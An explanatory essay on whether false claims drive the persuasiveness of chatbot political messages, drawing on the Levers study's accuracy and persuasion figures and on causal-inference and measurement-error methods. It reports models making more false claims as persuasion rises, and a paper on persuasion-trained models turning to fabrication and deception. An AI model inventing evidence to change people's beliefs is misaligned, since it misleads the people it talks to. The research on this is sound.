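# Whether False Claims Make Language Model Messages More Persuasive

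## Why persuasive AI messages and false claims appear together

AI persuasion is the use of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to change what people believe or support. Researchers measure it with survey experiments, in which the models and instructions that change opinions most also tend to produce the most false statements. These experiments don't directly show that false statements make a message more persuasive, because messages with more false statements usually also contain more of several other things.

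### How a persuasion experiment works

A participant first reads a political statement, for example that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if that makes food, fuel and housing more expensive. They rate it on a few scales from 0 to 100 (do you support this, would it be a bad idea, would it have good consequences), and the researchers average the answers into one attitude score. The survey software then randomly assigns some people to chat with a language model instructed to persuade them of the statement, and others, the control group, to chat with a model about a harmless topic such as dogs, cats or working from home. Afterwards everyone answers the same questions again.

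The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final attitudes on the 0 to 100 scale, measured in percentage points (pp). If the average is 69 in the group exposed to the persuading model and 60 in the control group, the effect is 9 pp.

The control group is needed because people's answers can change without any persuasion. Someone who has spent ten minutes in a survey may rate net zero differently the second time. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so these changes affect both groups equally and the remaining difference is due to the conversation. Analysts usually also adjust for each person's starting score, which makes the estimate more precise.

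This method measures the combined effect of whatever the experimenter assigned. If that was an instruction to use plenty of evidence, the experiment shows how the instruction affects opinions, but not which sentences in the resulting messages caused the effect.

### The Levers study

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* revealed this pattern. It appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Science* that December. The team ran three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but some people took part in more than one experiment, so there were 42,357 separate individuals. Participants each discussed one of 707 political stances with one of 19 models for two to ten turns. The average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

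The team varied the model, how it was trained, how much information it had about the participant, and the prompt (the written instructions given to the model before the conversation). One of the eight prompts told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others asked for storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, or "deep canvassing", which starts with open questions and a lot of listening. The information prompt told the model to lead with its best evidence, concentrate on facts the person was unlikely to know, and cite specific studies and experts. It did not ask for false claims, but it also did not tell the model to make sure its claims were true.

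Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract every fact-checkable claim that the persuasive chatbots made in about 91,000 conversations, 466,769 claims in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Claims that scored 50 or below count as false. The average score was 77, and 81% of the claims were rated accurate.

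The information prompt was the most persuasive, at 10.60 pp against 8.34 pp for the bare instruction to be persuasive, and it also produced the most claims. The researchers call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its information density. They fitted a line through the average claim count and average final attitude under each prompt, and found that each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 pp of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Information density accounted for 44% of the variability in persuasive effect across all conditions in the three experiments, and for 75% among the models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had trained for conversation themselves.

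That 0.30 pp does not isolate the effect of adding one more claim, because the prompts changed more than the number of claims. In the third experiment, the deep-canvassing prompt produced conversations built on open questions, with about 2 claims each, while the information prompt produced conversations built on statistics, with about 22. Those two kinds of conversation differ in nearly every other respect as well.

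### Where persuasion rose, accuracy usually fell

The third experiment gives the clearest view because it tested four commercial models with the same eight prompts. The figures below come from Hackenburg and colleagues, and "other prompts" is the average of the seven prompts other than the information prompt.

| Model | Prompt | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
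| GPT-4o (August 2024) | other prompts | 2.9 | 90% | 8.5 pp |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | information | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | other prompts | 8.3 | 82% | 10.5 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | information | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 pp |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | other prompts | 9.4 | 78% | 11.8 pp |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | information | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 pp |
| Grok-3 | other prompts | 13.0 | 73% | 9.0 pp |
| Grok-3 | information | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 pp |

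In all four models, the information prompt increased persuasion and the number of claims, but lowered the share of claims that were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, that share fell from 78% to 62%. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of 7 true and 2 false claims per conversation under the other prompts, and about 17 true and 10 or 11 false under the information prompt. The people who were persuaded more had therefore read many more true claims as well as many more false ones.

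Grok-3 with the information prompt made more claims than any other entry in the table, and more than half of them were false, yet it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which made 22 claims that were 72% accurate. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive on its own, but it is some evidence against the idea that AI messages persuade mainly because they contain false claims.

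Training produced the same association on a smaller scale. The team built a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one the reward model scored highest. For open models that the team had itself trained for ordinary chat, this increased persuasion by 2.32 pp, lowered accuracy by 2.22 pp, and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp each, the extra claims would explain only about a third of a point. False claims seem no better an explanation. The prompts in that experiment drew between two and nine claims on average, so the lower accuracy and the extra claims together amount to perhaps half a false claim more per conversation. That half a claim would have to be extraordinarily persuasive to account for 2.32 pp. The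 reward model's scores presumably reflected something else in the replies as well as the claims.

The team also asked how far persuasion goes when every setting favours it. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasion, then looked at what had happened in them. The effect was 15.9 pp, against 9.4 pp for the average condition. The models in those conversations made 22.5 claims each and 30.0% of the claims were false, against averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. (The July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues has slightly different figures, 22.1 claims and 29.7%.)

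There are exceptions, in which accuracy rises without a loss of persuasion. Supervised fine-tuning, which here meant training a model to imitate 9,270 unusually persuasive conversations, raised accuracy by 4.89 pp and hardly changed persuasion (+0.26 pp, well within chance). Among open models with identical chat training, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build the model was associated with 1.83 pp more persuasion, and the larger models were also reliably more accurate.

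Newer models make far more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the Levers study's persuasion prompt on 60 of that study's stances and reports 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the Levers study. The newer model is probably the reason, although the comparison was not controlled. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) counted about 37 claims per conversation from recent commercial models given the information prompt. Some of these models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders in the same experiments and others were far less accurate, which suggests that a high claim count does not determine the error rate.

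### Three explanations

Hackenburg and colleagues write that the Levers results are "equally consistent with inaccurate claims being either a byproduct or cause" of the extra persuasion. They lean towards byproduct, because neither a regression on false-claim counts nor a trial with a model told to fabricate showed extra persuasion. The results are ambiguous because the experimenters randomly assigned models, prompts and training methods, but not false claims, which the models produced along with everything else in their messages.

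False claims may appear in persuasive messages because they help persuade. A model can invent a statistic that is exactly as large, recent and relevant as its argument requires, while true statistics may not fit as well. Any process that selects for persuasion would then tend to produce more invented claims, even if nobody intended it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that misaligned behaviour rose substantially when models were trained with belief change as the only reward, because training rewarded any strategy associated with larger shifts in belief, whether or not it was acceptable. This result seems to suggest that fabrication helps persuade, but the paper traces fabrication to hallucination (a model producing false statements by mistake) as well as to deception, and a model can hallucinate more simply because it makes more claims.

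Another explanation is that pushing a model to make more claims produces both the persuasion and the errors. For any political stance, only a limited number of claims are true, relevant and new to the listener, and a model recalls only some of them. A model asked for five may be able to supply them, but if it is asked for thirty, the later ones will be less reliable. David Rand, a senior author of the Levers study, described in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* a model that runs out of accurate evidence and "has to start grasping at straws". The table above fits this explanation well, since accuracy fell within every model as the number of claims rose.

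Some experimental evidence also suggests that the number of claims is what persuades. In their 2026 work, Hackenburg and colleagues limited a set of models to the message length and typing speed of champion debaters. Claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points. The limits also shortened and slowed everything else in the messages, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of claims.

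Even if the number of claims is what makes a message persuasive, false claims might still contribute. Hackenburg and colleagues list several reasons why a message with more claims could be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a given person is receptive to. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In that case, a false claim that nobody notices would make the message more persuasive, but a true claim in its place would work just as well.

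The remaining possibility is that some other feature of the model or prompt, perhaps a confident manner, makes messages both more persuasive and less accurate. A model that states things flatly may persuade because it sounds sure, and may also be wrong more often because it leaves out the qualifications that would have made its statements correct. The information prompt includes an instruction to present facts "authoritatively". A comparison of two versions of GPT-4o also suggests a shared cause. The March 2025 version was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version and 12.53 pp less accurate, after further training by OpenAI whose details are not public. Lack of ability is unlikely to explain the false claims, because GPT-3.5's share of inaccurate claims in the second experiment was about 13 pp lower than that of GPT-4.5, a model released more than two years later.

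Some evidence counts against confidence as an explanation, though. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models used fewer words of emphasis and certainty than human persuaders did, and adjusting for such words left the models' persuasive advantage intact. Confidence could still explain why some models are more persuasive than others, since this comparison was between models and people.

These explanations could all be partly true, in different proportions for different models. If false claims persuade people in ways that true ones could not, then a developer who holds a model to the truth also makes it less persuasive, which gives a less scrupulous competitor an edge. But if false claims appear only because a model is producing more material, an accurate model with enough true material need not be less persuasive.

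## What it means to take a false claim away: deletion, replacement and correction

Suppose a chatbot arguing for net zero falsely tells someone that a heat pump saves the average household £900 a year. An editor could delete the sentence, replace the figure with a true one, or leave the sentence in and tell the reader afterwards that it is false. The developer could also instruct the model to use only accurate claims. The reader sees something different in each case, so each remedy can lead to a different estimate of how much the false claim was persuading people.

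### Comparing a message with one the reader never saw

Statisticians describe such comparisons in terms of potential outcomes. A participant would have one attitude after reading the original message and perhaps another after reading an edited version. The difference between the two is the effect of the edit on that person. Nobody can observe this difference directly, because nobody can read both versions for the first time. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, call the outcome that did not happen counterfactual. Researchers can still estimate the average difference across many people by giving a random half the original and the rest the edited version.

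The effect of a false claim therefore depends on which message the other half of participants reads, so researchers must specify that message before they can determine whether false claims make messages more persuasive.

### A simple model

The simplest way to see how the answers differ is to assume that every claim adds a fixed amount to the persuasive effect:

persuasive effect = a + bT × T + bF × F

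Here T is the number of true claims in the conversation and F is the number of false ones. bT is the effect of one more true claim, and bF is the effect of one more false claim. The baseline, a, covers everything else the conversation does, such as asking questions, appealing to the person's values or being polite.

Deletion reduces F to zero and leaves everything else unchanged, so it changes persuasion by −bF × F. Replacement swaps each false claim for a true one, so it changes persuasion by (bT − bF) × F.

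In the Levers study's most persuasive conversations, 30% of the 22.5 claims were false, which gives 6.75 false claims and 15.75 true ones. This illustration assumes that each true claim raises persuasion by 0.30 percentage points, the study's slope for claims in general.

| Value of one false claim (bF) | Change if all 6.75 are deleted | Change if all 6.75 are replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pp (worthless) | 0 | +2.0 pp |
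| 0.30 pp (same as a true claim) | −2.0 pp | 0 |
| 0.60 pp (twice a true claim) | −4.1 pp | −2.0 pp |

In the middle row, false claims are persuasive, but no more so than true ones. Deleting them reduces the effect by 2.0 pp, about an eighth of the 15.9 pp that those conversations achieved. In the top row, false claims don't persuade at all, and the model would be more persuasive if it used the space for true claims. An experiment that finds "no difference" could be evidence for the top row if the experimenters deleted the false claims, or for the middle row if they replaced them with true ones.

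bF could also be negative if readers notice the false claims and hold them against the model. Deleting the claims would then make the message more persuasive.

The same ambiguity affects regressions, including the one in which Hackenburg and colleagues found no extra persuasion from false claims. That regression controlled for the total number of claims. If N is that total, the model can be rewritten:

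bT × T + bF × F = bT × N + (bF − bT) × F

With the total number of claims, N, held fixed, adding a false claim means removing a true one. The coefficient on F is then bF − bT, which measures the effect of replacing a true claim with a false one. A coefficient of zero is consistent with the middle row of the table, where deleting the false claims would still reduce persuasion by 2 pp. To estimate the effect of deletion, an analyst has to hold the number of true claims fixed instead. Saying "all else equal" isn't enough, because the number of false claims can't change while both the number of true claims and the total stay constant.

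This also complicates the choice between "byproduct" and "cause". If false claims persuade exactly as well as true ones, they cause some of the persuasion, yet true claims could replace them without making the message less persuasive. A platform that strips failed claims out of messages needs to know the deletion effect. The replacement effect is closer to what a developer needs, because a model trained to be accurate can make other claims instead.

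### Why correction and truth constraints are different again

A correction leaves the false claim in place and adds a rebuttal. If the rebuttal cancelled the claim's influence exactly and did nothing else, attitudes would fall by bF × F, as they would under deletion. However, some people won't believe the rebuttal, and others may forget the £900 but keep the impression that heat pumps pay for themselves, so the correction would probably remove less than the claim had added.

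Correction could also remove more persuasion than the false claims added. Someone who learns that the chatbot got several figures wrong may start to doubt the accurate ones. Suppose that corrections halved the effect of the 15.75 true claims, from 0.30 pp each to 0.15 pp. The total effect would then fall by 2.4 pp, even if the false claims had never persuaded anybody. A large correction effect therefore does not prove that the false claims were what persuaded people.

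*Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) deals with a similar gap between what researchers tell people and what people believe. It shows that when the information changes few beliefs, the experiment will generally understate how much those beliefs matter. The method also needs an exclusion restriction, which here means that the added information may affect attitudes only by changing what people believe about the claim. In the paper's example of how this can fail, telling respondents a candidate's party may lead them to think the study is about parties and give party more weight than they otherwise would. A list of corrections may similarly lead participants to think the study is about dishonest chatbots.

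A truth constraint acts before the message is written. A model instructed to use only accurate claims may leave out some true claims because its confidence in them is low, add qualifications, or switch from statistics to moral arguments. The constraint's effect on persuasion is the change in the baseline plus bT times the change in true claims plus bF times the change in false ones.

Suppose each claim, true or false, adds 0.30 pp and the baseline stays the same. If the constrained model makes 12 true claims and 1 false one, instead of 15.75 and 6.75, persuasion falls by about 2.9 pp. If it makes 22 true claims and no false ones, persuasion falls by less than 0.2 pp. The two results differ even though a false claim is equally persuasive in both cases. A truth-constraint experiment is therefore a good way to measure how much such an instruction reduces a particular model's persuasiveness,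 but it doesn't reveal bF.

### When claims don't simply add up

The model assumes that every claim of a given kind adds equally to a message's persuasiveness, regardless of the surrounding text. This is probably wrong, and what we could learn from deleting, replacing or correcting a claim depends on how it is wrong.

The twentieth argument for net zero probably adds less than the second. Suppose the 22.5 claims together add 6.75 pp, as they do at 0.30 pp each, but their combined effect grows with the square root of their number, and true and false claims count alike. Deleting the 6.75 false claims then lowers the effect by 1.1 pp instead of 2.0 pp, because each additional claim adds less than the one before. Yet the false claims alone would have added 3.7 pp, so their contribution depends on how many true claims accompany them. Diminishing returns don't change the effect of replacement in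 this example, because the number of claims stays the same.

Some claims also support others. If the chatbot goes on to say that the savings will cover the cost of the heat pump within ten years, and that a government grant will shorten this further, both arguments depend on the £900. Without that figure, the sentence about the grant may still be true, but it adds little to the argument. Deleting one false claim can therefore weaken the message by more than the claim itself contributed. The editor also has to decide whether to cut the sentences that depended on it, which would remove true material too.

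An average can hide claims of this kind. If one false claim in a conversation adds 2 pp and the others add nothing, bF is still about 0.30 pp, the same as for a true claim. An experimenter who deletes one false claim at random from each message will mostly delete claims that have no effect.

Replacement is also difficult because a suitable true claim may not exist. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) gives a reason to expect this problem for some conclusions, which is that true positions "afford more, and more compelling, supporting evidence" than false or ambiguous ones. Someone defending net zero can usually find another accurate figure, but very few are available to support the claim that the moon landings were faked. However, the same paper raises the possibility that invented facts persuade just as well as true ones.

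Suppose again that true and false claims each add 0.30 pp, but that only 3 of the 6.75 false claims have a true substitute. Restricting the model to true claims now reduces its persuasive effect by 1.1 pp, even though a false claim is no more persuasive than a true one. Researchers who keep only the messages for which they found replacements will miss this reduction, because they leave out the topics where true evidence is scarce.

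### Following the effect of a prompt through false claims

In most chat experiments, researchers randomly assign prompts instead of editing messages. The prompts change how many false claims the model makes, and the researchers then try to estimate how much of the prompt's effect came from that change. This is mediation analysis, and the number of false claims is the mediator.

The information prompt raised the persuasiveness of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o by 3.6 percentage points over the other prompts, and raised the model's false claims from roughly 2.1 to 10.6 per conversation. Mediation analysis distinguishes several effects of switching prompts, and each requires its own assumptions.

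The total effect is the full 3.6 pp, regardless of how it came about. Random assignment of the prompts is enough to estimate it, provided that one participant's prompt doesn't affect another participant's answers.

The controlled direct effect is the difference that would remain between the prompts if both produced the same number of false claims, such as zero. If each false claim adds 0.30 pp, deleting them all would reduce the information prompt's effect by 3.2 pp and that of the other prompts by 0.6 pp, leaving a difference of about 1 pp. To estimate the controlled direct effect, researchers must either set the number of false claims themselves or adjust for everything that influences both that number and people's attitudes.

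Acharya and colleagues recommend setting the mediator by experiment, and demonstrate the method with imaginary nominees to the US Supreme Court. Some respondents saw profiles that gave the nominee's race but not party, while others saw both. Among the 583 Democrats, black nominees received more support than white ones when the profile didn't mention party. Stating the party reduced this advantage, which suggests that some of it came from respondents guessing that black nominees were Democrats.

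A version for false claims would need four groups. Two would read messages written under different prompts, and two would read the same messages with the false claims deleted. If deletion reduced the difference between prompts from 3.6 pp to 1 pp, the false claims would help to explain the other 2.6 pp, which Acharya and colleagues call the eliminated effect. This combines the effect of the extra false claims with any tendency for a false claim to work better under one prompt than another, for instance because the information prompt surrounds it with real statistics. Their design can't separate these two parts, but it doesn't need to assume that the number of false claims was random.

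The natural indirect effect isolates the first part. It keeps the information prompt and its other effects fixed, but changes the number of false claims to what the same person would have received under another prompt. In the example, this is a reduction of 8.5 false claims, which corresponds to about 2.6 pp if bF is 0.30. Estimating the effect relies on a stronger assumption, because no participant can receive the messages from one prompt with the false-claim count from another.

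That assumption, called sequential ignorability, has two parts. First, the prompt must be as good as randomly assigned, which the experiment guarantees. Second, among people with the same prompt and the same measured characteristics before the conversation, the number of false claims must also be as good as random. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, prove that researchers can recover the average indirect effect from the data under this assumption. They also warn that the assumption may be too strong in many applications, and offer a sensitivity analysis to check whether the result would hold if there were an unmeasured common cause.

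The second part is hard to believe for conversations with a chatbot. A participant who keeps asking for evidence will get more claims from the model, false ones included, and may also be harder to persuade. Researchers can adjust for some of this by measuring opinions and political knowledge beforehand. They can't adjust for true claims or message length in the same way, because the prompt changes both. Imai and colleagues explain in their 2011 paper that the assumption fails if another consequence of the treatment influences both the mediator and the outcome, even when researchers have measured it. An information prompt that makes the model write longer answers is likely to cause this problem, since longer answers have room for more true and false claims.

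A common shortcut is to add the number of false claims to a regression as a control and see whether the prompt's effect disappears. *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016) shows that this can bias the estimates and describes how to estimate the controlled direct effect instead.

Two separate experiments, one showing that a prompt increases false claims and another that false claims increase persuasion, don't establish that the prompt persuades through false claims either. Imai and colleagues give a numerical example in which the treatment's average effect on the mediator and the mediator's average effect on the outcome are both 0.2, but the indirect effect is −0.2. This happens because the treatment tends to raise the mediator in people on whom the mediator has a negative effect. Something similar could happen if the participants who demand evidence, and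 so receive more false claims, are also the ones who notice that the claims are false.

### When the message itself is the treatment

Mediation analysis suits experiments in which the prompt comes first and each person gets a different conversation. Deletion and replacement experiments often use finished messages instead, and everyone in a group may read the same one. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, argue that natural direct and indirect effects have no meaning in that setting. Everyone who reads the text gets the same false claims, and removing the claims changes the text. Researchers can still ask how much a feature matters on average across many texts with a similar mix of other features.

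Randomly assigning texts to people doesn't answer this by itself, because the texts can differ in more than one way even when the groups of readers are alike. Fong and Grimmer illustrate the problem with invented figures for campaign advertising. In their example, an advertisement's negativity reduces turnout by 8 percentage points on average. But the negative advertisements also discuss policy less often, and discussing policy raises turnout, so a simple comparison of the two groups of readers gives a reduction of 10.7 points.

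If an editor replaces a false £900 with a true £200, the new message is more accurate, but its argument is also weaker. Any difference in persuasion could come from either change. Fong and Grimmer call this problem aliasing, and it is easy to introduce by accident when replacing a false claim. They reviewed experiments published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019, and judged that 66% of the 29 survey experiments were open to it. 97% of the survey experiments used only one text for each condition, so their results might not hold for other wordings.

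Their remedy is to use many versions of each message, and to measure and adjust for the other features that vary with the one being studied. Confounding features are easier to measure in texts than in most things social scientists study, because they are all on the page. Language models also make it easy to write hundreds of versions, and *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) proposes using these models to make conclusions about the effects of texts more reliable.

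Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for features that result from the one under study. The harsh tone of a negative advertisement, for example, is part of what makes it negative.

True replacements for false claims are hard to match on how striking they are, because an invented figure such as £900 will often be more striking than the best true one. If researchers accept only replacements as large and precise as the original, they test whether falsity itself affects readers, and it probably has little effect if readers can't tell. If researchers use the best true claim available, they also measure the advantage of being free to invent. The second comparison is closer to the choice a developer faces, and it could show that accuracy makes messages less persuasive even where the first shows no such effect.

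## Labelling claims as true or false, and what mislabelling does to the answer

To compare the persuasive effects of true and false claims, researchers have to know which claims are false. Transcripts can contain hundreds of thousands of claims, so language models do most of the labelling, and they make mistakes. Random mistakes make the measured difference in persuasiveness between true and false claims smaller than the real one. Mistakes that depend on how persuasive a claim is can make a difference appear where there is none.

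### From a conversation to a count of false claims

In the Levers study, GPT-4o extracted claims from one chatbot message at a time. It was told to leave out common knowledge and to write each claim so that it made sense on its own, including any country, date, source or qualification. The search-enabled version of GPT-4o scored the claims one at a time, without seeing the conversation, and gave a short explanation and links to its sources with each score.

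Because of these steps, a figure that a chatbot repeats in three messages can count as three claims. The number of false claims can also understate how much a model has made up, because inventions that nobody could check may not count at all. For example, the study's storytelling prompt told models to describe the experiences of "someone you spoke to recently ONLINE". The chatbot has presumably spoken to no such person, but its story may contain nothing that GPT-4o would extract as a fact-checkable claim.

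### How well the labels match human judgement

Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in each of 198 messages and score their accuracy from 0 to 100. The table shows the correlation between the fact-checkers' results and the model's, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and spacing.

| Comparison | Number of claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker A and the model | 0.93 | 0.69 |
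| Fact-checker B and the model | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Average of A and B, and the model | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| A and B with each other | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The model's accuracy scores agreed with each fact-checker's scores at least as well as the two fact-checkers' scores agreed with each other. If the fact-checkers make unrelated errors of similar size, even a perfect measure of accuracy would correlate at only about 0.90 with their average score. The model's scores correlated with that average at 0.84, which is close to this limit.

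However, these correlations reveal little about individual claims. They compare averages for whole messages, so a score that is too high can offset one that is too low. The researchers also chose messages whose accuracy ranged evenly from 0 to 100, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a typical sample, where most messages are largely accurate. And if a model scored everything 20 points too low, its scores would still correlate perfectly with the fact-checkers' scores, but many true claims would fall below the cutoff of 50.

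All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the most accurate models in the study. Versions of GPT-4o also extracted and scored the claims, so they might have shared the same misconceptions as the model that wrote the messages. The validation doesn't establish how well the procedure works on Grok-3 or GPT-4.5, which made more false claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* relies on the same validation for messages from GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer model.

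A separate test gives some idea of how good the scoring model is. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave it about 6,100 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated on a six-point scale. They used macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model gives a label wrongly or fails to give it where it applies. Ordinary models without web search scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46% of the search model's answers linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim. Few of a chatbot's claims about British policy will have an article like that, so the model would probably do worse on them.

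DeVerna and colleagues also found that the search models tended to cite left-leaning sources, most of them rated highly reliable. This could reflect bias in the models or their search results, or left-leaning sources being more accurate on average. If the cause is bias, the models may rate claims that support conservative positions as less accurate than they are.

### Where to draw the line

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports scores for the 12,681 claims its procedure found in 1,500 conversations. The average score was 90.3. Of the 545 claims that scored 50 or below, 284 scored exactly 50, so the number labelled false depends heavily on whether a score of 50 counts as false.

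| A claim is false if it scores | False claims | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or below | 249 | 2.0% |
| below 50 | 261 | 2.1% |
| 50 or below (the study's rule) | 545 | 4.3% |
| below 90 | about 3,800 | 30.0% |

The scoring instructions define only the two ends of the scale, so a score of 50 could mean that a claim is half right, that experts disagree about it, or that the model found no evidence either way. If half of the 284 claims that scored 50 are true, and every claim with a lower score is false, then 26% of the claims that the study labels false are true.

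The cutoff matters less for ranking models than for testing whether false claims persuade better than true ones, because that test depends on putting each claim in the right group. In the third Levers experiment, the models ranked in the same order by average score and by share of claims above the cutoff. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 81.8, with 88.8% of claims above the cutoff; the March 2025 version averaged 71.4, with 76.2%; and Grok-3 averaged 65.7, with 68.8%.

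Claims that nobody can verify don't clearly belong in either group. DeVerna and colleagues let models answer "Not Enough Information", but the Levers instructions required a number. Leaving out unverifiable claims would avoid treating true but obscure statements as false. However, it could also remove many of the fabrications that the analyst wants to examine, because a search for an invented study may find nothing. Counting them all as false keeps the fabrications but mixes them with obscure truths.

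Misleading someone with true statements, which is called paltering, causes a different problem. A chatbot might report that one family saved £900 a year with a heat pump, without mentioning that their old heating was unusually expensive. PolitiFact rates a partially accurate statement that leaves out important details "Half true". The Levers scoring instructions cover accuracy but don't mention omissions, so the £900 claim could score anywhere from 50 to 100.

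Paltering means misleading people with true statements. If it persuades people in the same way as lying, labelling paltering claims as true will make true claims look more persuasive. Labelling them as false creates a problem for a developer who wants to know what would happen if a model avoided false statements, because the model could still palter.

Researchers also have to choose whether to count false claims or measure their share of all claims. A conversation with 10 false claims out of 30 has a lower share than one with 2 out of 4, although it exposes the reader to five times as many. Adding true claims also lowers the share, even if the number of false ones stays the same. The share is undefined when a conversation contains no claims, so both studies leave those conversations out of their accuracy figures. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* excluded 52 such conversations.

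Counts avoid these problems but depend on how the extracting model divides a sentence into claims. As a check, Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their information density analysis using participants' agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot", and found the same pattern. No similar check exists for false claims, because people who believed a false claim can't report that they read one.

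### How random mistakes shrink the difference

Suppose that a share p of the claims labelled false really are false, and a share q of those labelled true really are true. As before, one false claim adds bF to the persuasive effect and one true claim adds bT. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to how persuasive a claim is, the average effect of a claim in each group is:

labelled false: p × bF + (1 − p) × bT

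labelled true: q × bT + (1 − q) × bF

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured difference = (p + q − 1) × (bF − bT)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the measured difference is 0.7 times the real one. If a false claim really adds 0.60 pp and a true one 0.30 pp, claims labelled false will appear to add 0.54 pp each and those labelled true 0.33 pp, so the measured difference is 0.21 pp instead of 0.30 pp. If labels were assigned by tossing a coin, p + q would equal 1 and the measured difference would be zero. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, traces the general result, that mislabelling weakens the estimated effect of a yes-or-no variable, to a 1973 paper by Aigner.

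The loss can be large even when the fact-checking model is almost always right. Suppose a model detects 90% of false claims and wrongly labels 3% of true ones as false. If 20 of 1,000 claims are false, it correctly labels 18 of them but also labels about 29 true claims as false. It labels 97% of the claims correctly, but only 38% of those it labels false are false, and the measured difference between true and false claims is about 62% smaller than the real one. If 550 of the 1,000 claims were false, roughly the proportion for Grok-3 under the information prompt, the same error rates would shrink the difference by only about 14%. The effect of the remaining false claims therefore becomes harder to measure as chatbots become more accurate.

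Random labelling mistakes don't create a difference where none exists, but they make a result of "no difference" less informative. Suppose an analysis finds that a false claim adds between 0.10 pp less and 0.10 pp more than a true one. If mislabelling has shrunk the difference by 30%, the real range is about 0.14 pp in either direction. If it has shrunk the difference by 62%, the range is about 0.26 pp in either direction, which is nearly as large as the 0.30 pp associated with one additional claim in the Levers study.

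Collecting more conversations won't solve this, because the labels remain just as inaccurate and the estimate only becomes more precise around the wrong number. Farahat studied 35,618 job advertisements that a language model had labelled as remote or not, and drew 200 new samples of the same size from them. The usual 95% confidence interval for the association between remote work and pay missed the correct value in all 200 samples.

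The formula applies to comparisons between individual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues' regression on false claims instead compared averages for whole experimental conditions, where random mistakes largely cancel out, so mislabelling distorts the result differently. With the error rates above, replacing one true claim with a false one raises the number of claims labelled false by only 0.87 on average, which makes the effect per claim labelled false look about 15% larger than it is. This assumes that the error rates are the same in every condition, which is doubtful, because a prompt that asks for statistics produces different claims from one that asks for stories.

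### When mistakes depend on how persuasive a claim is

Exact figures may be more persuasive than general statements and also harder to label correctly. Suppose an exact figure adds 0.50 pp and a general statement adds 0.20 pp, whether true or false. Suppose also that 800 of 1,000 claims are true and 200 are false, and that half of each group are exact figures. True and false claims are then equally persuasive, each adding 0.35 pp on average.

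Now suppose the fact-checking model mislabels 20% of the true figures as false, perhaps because its sources give slightly different numbers, but labels everything else correctly. The group labelled false gains 80 unusually persuasive true claims. Its average rises to 0.39 pp, while the average for claims labelled true falls to 0.33 pp, so false claims appear more persuasive than true ones even though they aren't.

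Mislabelling can also make false claims appear less persuasive than true ones. If the model instead labels 40% of the false figures as true because they look like real research findings, and makes no other mistakes, the claims labelled false add 0.31 pp on average and those labelled true add 0.36 pp.

Such mistakes had a serious effect in Farahat's analysis of job advertisements. The model rarely labelled an on-site job as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to miss jobs whose long advertisements mentioned remote work only once, and longer advertisements were usually for better-paid jobs. As a result, the analysis understated the pay difference between remote and on-site jobs by nearly 40%. About two thirds of this bias came from which jobs the model missed, and only a third from how many it missed. A fact-checking model could make similar errors, because it reads the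 same wording that persuades the participant.

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) uses the term "differential errors" for mistakes that are related to the outcome. Its review of studies that used machine learning to classify text found only one that corrected for misclassification.

### Using a hand-checked sample

Researchers can correct the bias by having people label a random sample of the claims. They compare the results from the human and model labels within that sample, then use the difference to adjust the result for the full set. *Large Language Models* (2024) shows that a small random sample can remove the bias from a regression. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes two families of methods that rely on the sample being random, not on assumptions about how the model makes mistakes.

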